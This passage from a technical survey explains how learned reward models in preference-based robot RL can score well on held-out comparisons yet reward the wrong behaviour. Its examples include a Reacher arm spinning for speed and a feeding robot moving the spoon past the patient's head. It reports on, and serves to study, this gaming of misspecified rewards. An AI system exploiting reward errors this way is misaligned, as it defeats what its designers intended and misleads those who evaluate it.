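Correcting such an error takes information that the model didn't have. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026) uses a lightweight image-and-text model for most labels and sends selected questions to a more reliable labeller. The answers are also used to retrain the lightweight model. More camera views can also help. In Liang and colleagues' tests, all five evaluators that could take several camera views as separate inputs did better with one poor view and two others than with a single view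 that showed everything needed.

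## Tests of whether the learned reward matches the intended task

Whether people or models supply the labels, reward models are usually tested for accuracy on withheld comparisons, which normally come from the same recordings as the training pairs. If fast robots happened to win most of the training comparisons, they probably won most of the withheld ones too, so a reward model that relies on speed scores well. A policy trained on this reward can behave in ways that don't appear in the recordings, and speed may have nothing to do with the quality of that behaviour. Fluri and colleagues proved that low error and high regret can occur together, but their theorem does not establish how often this happens.

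### Accurate rewards and failed policies

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) is the founding study of this failure. It covers three main simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth. In Itch Scratching, a robot scratches a spot on the patient's arm.

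For each task, the researchers trained an expert policy on the programmed reward and recorded it while replacing from 0% to 100% of its actions with random ones. A program compared every pair from 324 recordings, which gave 52,326 error-free labels. The test set contained 1,770 pairs from 60 other recordings. In each cell below with two numbers, the first is for a policy trained on the learned reward and the second is for one trained on the programmed reward.

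| Task | Test accuracy | Learned return | Programmed return | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45 / 3 | −43 / −6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277 / 124 | −27 / 129 | 60% / 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 17 / 10 | −47 / 248 | 1% / 97% |

The failing policies score higher on the learned reward than policies that do the task well, so the reward itself is wrong. If reinforcement learning had failed to optimise the learned reward, the failing policies would score low on it.

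In Reacher, the policy learned to fold up the arm and spin it. Faster joint movement went together with slightly higher reward in the recordings, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. This weight had little effect at the recorded speeds, but the policy could get a lot of reward by spinning the arm much faster. In the Feeding recordings, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward a change in the signed distance to the mouth instead of closeness to it, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

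More data of the same kind did not reliably help. Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the reward model's test accuracy on Reacher from 93.9% to 96.6%, but the policy's return under the programmed reward fell from −13 to −43. In Feeding, the same increase raised success from 6% to 60%. In the Cheetah running task, the policy's return was poor with the largest dataset, but Tien and colleagues attribute this mainly to reinforcement learning, because the rewards learned from the larger datasets scored the expert about as highly as the trained policy or higher. Cheetah's programmed reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward model receives as an input.

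### Irrelevant inputs, wrong labels and missing inputs

Reacher's programmed reward depends only on the distance to the target and the torques. When Tien and colleagues removed irrelevant inputs such as joint angles and velocities, performance improved greatly, almost in proportion to the number removed. Removing irrelevant inputs did not help in Feeding, because the main error there involved the spoon's position, which is relevant.

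They also trained reward models on labels from B-Pref's simulated labellers. Test accuracy stayed high while the policies got much worse. The stochastic labeller, which errs mostly on near-ties, mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs. The reward model trained on its labels was at least as accurate on the test set as one trained on perfect labels. Some models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5%.

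Missing inputs did severe damage. In one Feeding test, policies succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model had every relevant input, and 4% when it had no information about the food. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it. A policy trained on the programmed reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the missing information mattered for learning the reward, not for doing the task. (The 97% is well above the 60% in the main results, so the set-up presumably differed.)

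The reward model failed in Itch Scratching even though it had all the relevant inputs. Scratching requires contact, movement from the previous contact point and limited force, all at once. Performance rose sharply only when the researchers added an input that directly indicated whether the robot had just scratched.

### Misleading cues in recorded data

In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six small grid-world tasks, each with a misleading cue. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops, so calm water predicts success in recordings of good runs, but the agent can calm the water by stopping anywhere. In the other three tasks, the position or colour of the right object follows one pattern in 90% of training cases, and the pattern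 disappears in testing.

Their remedy, IMPEC, keeps the recordings in a ranked chain. The program picks the recording whose rank would give the most information about the reward model's parameters, and the labeller's answers place it in the chain. The program then adds a label for every comparison that this position implies. With 15 recordings in the chain, four answers are enough to place a new one and yield 15 labels.

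With the same number of questions, IMPEC raised the average return from 8.7 to 17.7 in a task with lava, and from 3.5 to 7.2 in a version where the goal moves. Every method did poorly on the task of finding the right door. Each result averages five runs, and Chen and colleagues describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong. The averages differed mainly because the other methods more often learned the misleading cue.

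IMPEC may also be sensitive to wrong labels, as the IMPEC paper acknowledges. Suppose the new recording is better than all 15 existing ones, but the labeller wrongly ranks it below the middle one. Even if the remaining answers are right, the new recording ends up below eight others, so one mistake produces eight wrong labels.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) extends such tests to cues that are perfectly correlated with the right answer in training. In its simulated tasks, a robot must handle the larger of two cubes. When the task is to pick up the cube, the larger one is always red in training and blue in testing. An ordinary reward model was 98% accurate on withheld pairs with the training colours and 54% accurate with the test colours. With camera images as input, its accuracy fell from 83% to 17%, so it mostly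 followed the colour.

They add a reason to each label, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a vector $\psi$, and the program splits each clip's vector $\phi$ into a part along $\psi$ and a remainder:

$$\phi_\parallel = \frac{\phi^\top\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_\perp = \phi - \phi_\parallel.$$

Training makes the reward from $\phi_\parallel$ explain the label and, in the stricter version, makes the reward from $\phi_\perp$ nearly equal for both clips. With two tasks in training, accuracy after the swap rose to 82%, and it was still 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons had reasons. Policies also succeeded more often than those trained with the other methods. However, a program supplied the reasons, which were always correct. The method therefore works when someone can name what matters, but nobody has yet shown how well it works with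 reasons given by people.

### Distances between reward functions

Comparing the learned reward with the true one directly avoids training a policy, but simply subtracting them doesn't work, since two rewards can have very different numbers and the same best policy. EPIC, which Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, first removes potential shaping by computing

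$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are independent random draws. It then measures the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards and reports $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. This is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. The distance bounds the regret of optimal policies, and in experiments it predicted the returns of trained policies even in new environments.

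The measured distance between two rewards depends on which states and actions the tester draws. In Feeding, Tien and colleagues found that on the recorded behaviour, a reward learned from the stochastic labeller was closer to the programmed reward than one learned from perfect labels (0.136 against 0.165). On behaviour from policy training, the reward learned from perfect labels was closer (0.130 against 0.164). A tester who uses only the original recordings can therefore pick the worse reward, as can one who relies on held-out accuracy. Drawing states independently can also pair a fallen robot with an upright next state, and comparisons of real behaviour provide no evidence about the reward for such impossible movements.

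Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, prove that EPIC bounds worst-case regret, as they define it, neither from above nor from below. Their own family of distances does both. One version picks any policy $\pi$, computes its value function $V^\pi$ separately under each reward, and standardises the reward to

$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R(s,a,s') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(s')\big].$$

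It then divides each result by its overall size and measures the distance between them. In the example of the robot that kneels before standing, if $\pi$ kneels and then stands, the value of lying down is 3.5 under both rewards, while the value of kneeling is 5 under the original and −5 under the changed one. The results for the movements "lying to kneeling", "kneeling to standing", "lying to standing" and "kneeling to lying" are then 0, 0, −1.5 and −1.85 under both rewards, so the distance is zero.

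A small STARC distance guarantees low regret, but only in the environment that the tester used. For example, the false reward for the risky leap has a distance of zero from the true one on the old floor, but it would make the agent avoid a good leap on the better floor. Testers also need to know the environment's dynamics to compute a STARC distance, and the proofs assume finitely many states and actions. Both kinds of distance can be computed only with the true reward, which testers usually have only in a benchmark.

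### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient needs only comparisons. It measures how well a reward function's ranking of trajectories agrees with a person's:

$$\text{TAC} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}.$$

Here $P$ is the number of pairs on which the reward and the person agree, and $Q$ is the number on which they disagree. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only for the person. The score ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

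Suppose a person ranks four walks A, B, C and D from best to worst, and the reward gives them returns of 12, 7, 9 and 7. The reward orders four of the six pairs as the person did (A–B, A–C, A–D and C–D), reverses B–C, and ties B with D. The coefficient is $3/\sqrt{6 \times 5} \approx 0.55$.

This score helped practitioners set reward weights in the Lunar Lander study by Muslimani and colleagues. The landing rate was 63% with the score and 20% without it (standard errors of 18 and 20 percentage points), a difference that was just significant ($p = 0.042$). Practitioners with the score also reported about 30% less mental workload, but they adjusted the weights 44 times on average, only slightly less often than the others.

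Like high held-out accuracy, a high coefficient shows agreement with the labels only on the trajectories in the comparisons, and those labels may be wrong. If 20% of the labels are wrong and there are no ties, the true reward scores only $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$, while a reward that matches every label, including the wrong ones, scores 1.

### Rewards that people can read

If people can read a learned reward, they may notice that it relies on a mistaken cue before any agent acts on it. Bewley and colleagues learn *reward trees*, which use rules such as "altitude below 50" to sort steps into groups called leaves, with one reward per leaf. The program first estimates each trajectory's return from the comparisons. It then sets a leaf's reward by averaging the return per step of the trajectories that pass through it, weighted by how many steps each spends there. If a trajectory averaging 0.8 per step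 spends 30 steps in a leaf and one averaging 0.2 spends 10, the leaf's reward is 0.65. The program repeatedly adds the rule that most reduces the number of wrongly predicted comparisons, then prunes the tree.

On three simulated aircraft tasks, the trees had about 20 leaves. Their median regret was 4% to 12% of the gap between a policy with the programmed reward and a random policy, compared with at most about 1% for neural networks. Performance stayed reasonably good until about 20% of the labels were wrong.

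In the Chase task, an aircraft must follow another at a distance of 20 without dropping below an altitude of 50. The best reward tree had 17 leaves, and its rules captured the altitude limit. But no rule used a distance threshold below 43.3, and some used quantities that the programmed reward ignores, such as closing speed. One leaf gave a high reward for being far away, based on a single step from a good flight. The policy trained on the tree still did slightly better than one trained on the programmed reward, so an unexpected rule is worth investigating but doesn't prove that the learned reward has failed. Inspecting a tree this way also requires inputs that the reader can interpret, which rules out raw camera images.

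For neural networks, researchers can compute *saliency maps*, which show how much each input changes the predicted reward. Tien and colleagues used them to find the weight on joint speed. Michaud, Gleave and Russell used them in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) to find that a grid-world reward model had learned something other than the true reward. The model still trained a good policy in a changed grid with a second goal. They argue that it would fail if the grid contained an object that destroys goals, because the learned reward would lead the agent to that object.

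### Training a second agent on the same reward

Another test is to freeze the final reward model and train a new agent on it from scratch. The original agent learned while the reward model was changing, so it may do well even if a new agent couldn't learn the task from the final model alone.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, trained new agents on learned rewards for the Cheetah, with 50 retraining runs for each training budget. When the original agent practised longer between batches of labels, its own return rose but the new agents' returns fell. With eight million steps of practice instead of one million, most of the compared clips showed good running. The researchers suspect that the reward model then had too little data on the poor and middling movement that new agents start with.

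They also used a small grid with two rooms, where the agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. With a single reward model, almost as many new agents did much worse than the original agent as did much better. With the average of five reward models, every new agent did at least as well as the original. The recordings rarely covered the outer room, so single models sometimes gave high rewards there by accident. Averaging reduced those errors. More practice did not cause significantly more failures in the grid experiments, so the Cheetah result may not generalise.

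Retraining shows what behaviour the learned reward produces, but it takes a full training run, and someone still has to judge the new agent. McKinney and colleagues used the programmed return for this. On a task without a programmed return, people would have to watch the agent, and they would miss the same hidden differences as before. A new agent can also fail because the task is hard to explore, even if the reward is right.

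### Ten correct labels and the wrong reward

None of these checks changes the reward, and confidence weighting can't correct it either. Suppose people want the walking robot to lift both feet instead of dragging one. In each of ten comparisons, one robot lifts both feet and moves two metres per second faster than the other. Every labeller immediately picks the one that lifts both feet, so all ten labels are right and all ten weights are high.

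Let the reward of a clip be $w_1 g + w_2 v$, where $g$ is 1 if the robot lifts both feet and 0 otherwise, and $v$ is its speed in metres per second. The margin in every pair is $w_1 + 2w_2$. Training from zero weights raises $w_2$ twice as fast as $w_1$, because the robots in each pair differ by 2 in $v$ and by 1 in $g$. When the weights reach 1 and 2, the margin is 5 and the model predicts each label with probability 0.993. But a robot dragging its foot at three metres per second scores 6, while one lifting both feet at two metres per second scores 5.

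Confidence weights scale how much each comparison changes the reward model, and all ten comparisons change it in the same direction. Any positive weights therefore affect only how fast the model learns, not the balance between gait and speed. Reward weights of −1 and 1 would also predict all ten labels correctly, although they penalise lifting both feet. The labels in Tien and colleagues' main experiments also contained no errors for a confidence method to remove.

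An eleventh comparison could correct the reward. In it, the robot that lifts both feet is two metres per second slower, and the labeller still picks it. The current reward gives this choice a margin of −3, so the label has a loss of about 3.05, compared with 0.007 for the others. TREND, which keeps the 60% of labels with the smallest losses, would probably discard it, and so would RIME at the threshold of 0.97 it reached on the Walker. If the program keeps the label at full weight, $w_2$ settles near 0.58 while $w_1$ continues to grow, and gait comes to dominate. At a weight of 0.2, $w_2$ settles near 0.98, so the correction takes longer. Methods that use the current reward model to assess labels can therefore discard the ones that would correct it.

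Weighting labels by the labeller's stated confidence would keep the eleventh label but wouldn't prompt anyone to ask the question. Weighting can still help indirectly. Even a few wrong labels made Tien and colleagues' policies worse, so removing such labels may prevent some failures.

### Ways to separate speed from gait

Adding comparisons works if the new pairs break the correlation. Hwang and colleagues increased the number of comparisons from 200 to 2,000 per task while the larger cube kept its colour, and the methods that didn't separate out the stated reason improved only slightly. IMPEC's results suggest that choosing questions well can help when the recordings already contain some exceptions to the correlation. If no recording shows a robot that is both slow and careful, someone has to make a new recording that does.

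Changing the environment can produce such cases, for example by adding rough ground where a careful robot must slow down. CRED searches for informative scenes automatically, but its tests did not include a misleading cue of this kind. In the image-based cube experiments, adding three other tasks, two with the opposite colour pattern, raised an ordinary model's accuracy on picking after the swap from 17% to 53%, which is still close to guessing. Adding only one task with the opposite pattern did not help.

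Further labels during training should help in principle, because the agent will soon drag its foot at high speed and labellers can reject the result. The 2017 Pong agent supports this, since it learned endless rallies when all its labels came at the start. In a preliminary test by Tien and colleagues, however, the policy still performed poorly after 50 rounds of further comparisons, even though test error was very low. In each round, they sampled ten trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the old recordings, and updated both the reward and the policy. Penalising the policy for leaving the recorded behaviour made performance worse, because the agent exploited errors in the penalty as well.

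Removing speed from the reward model's inputs would solve the problem in this example, as removing joint velocities did for Reacher. But this fix requires knowing that speed is irrelevant, and it would be a mistake if people also wanted the robot to move quickly.
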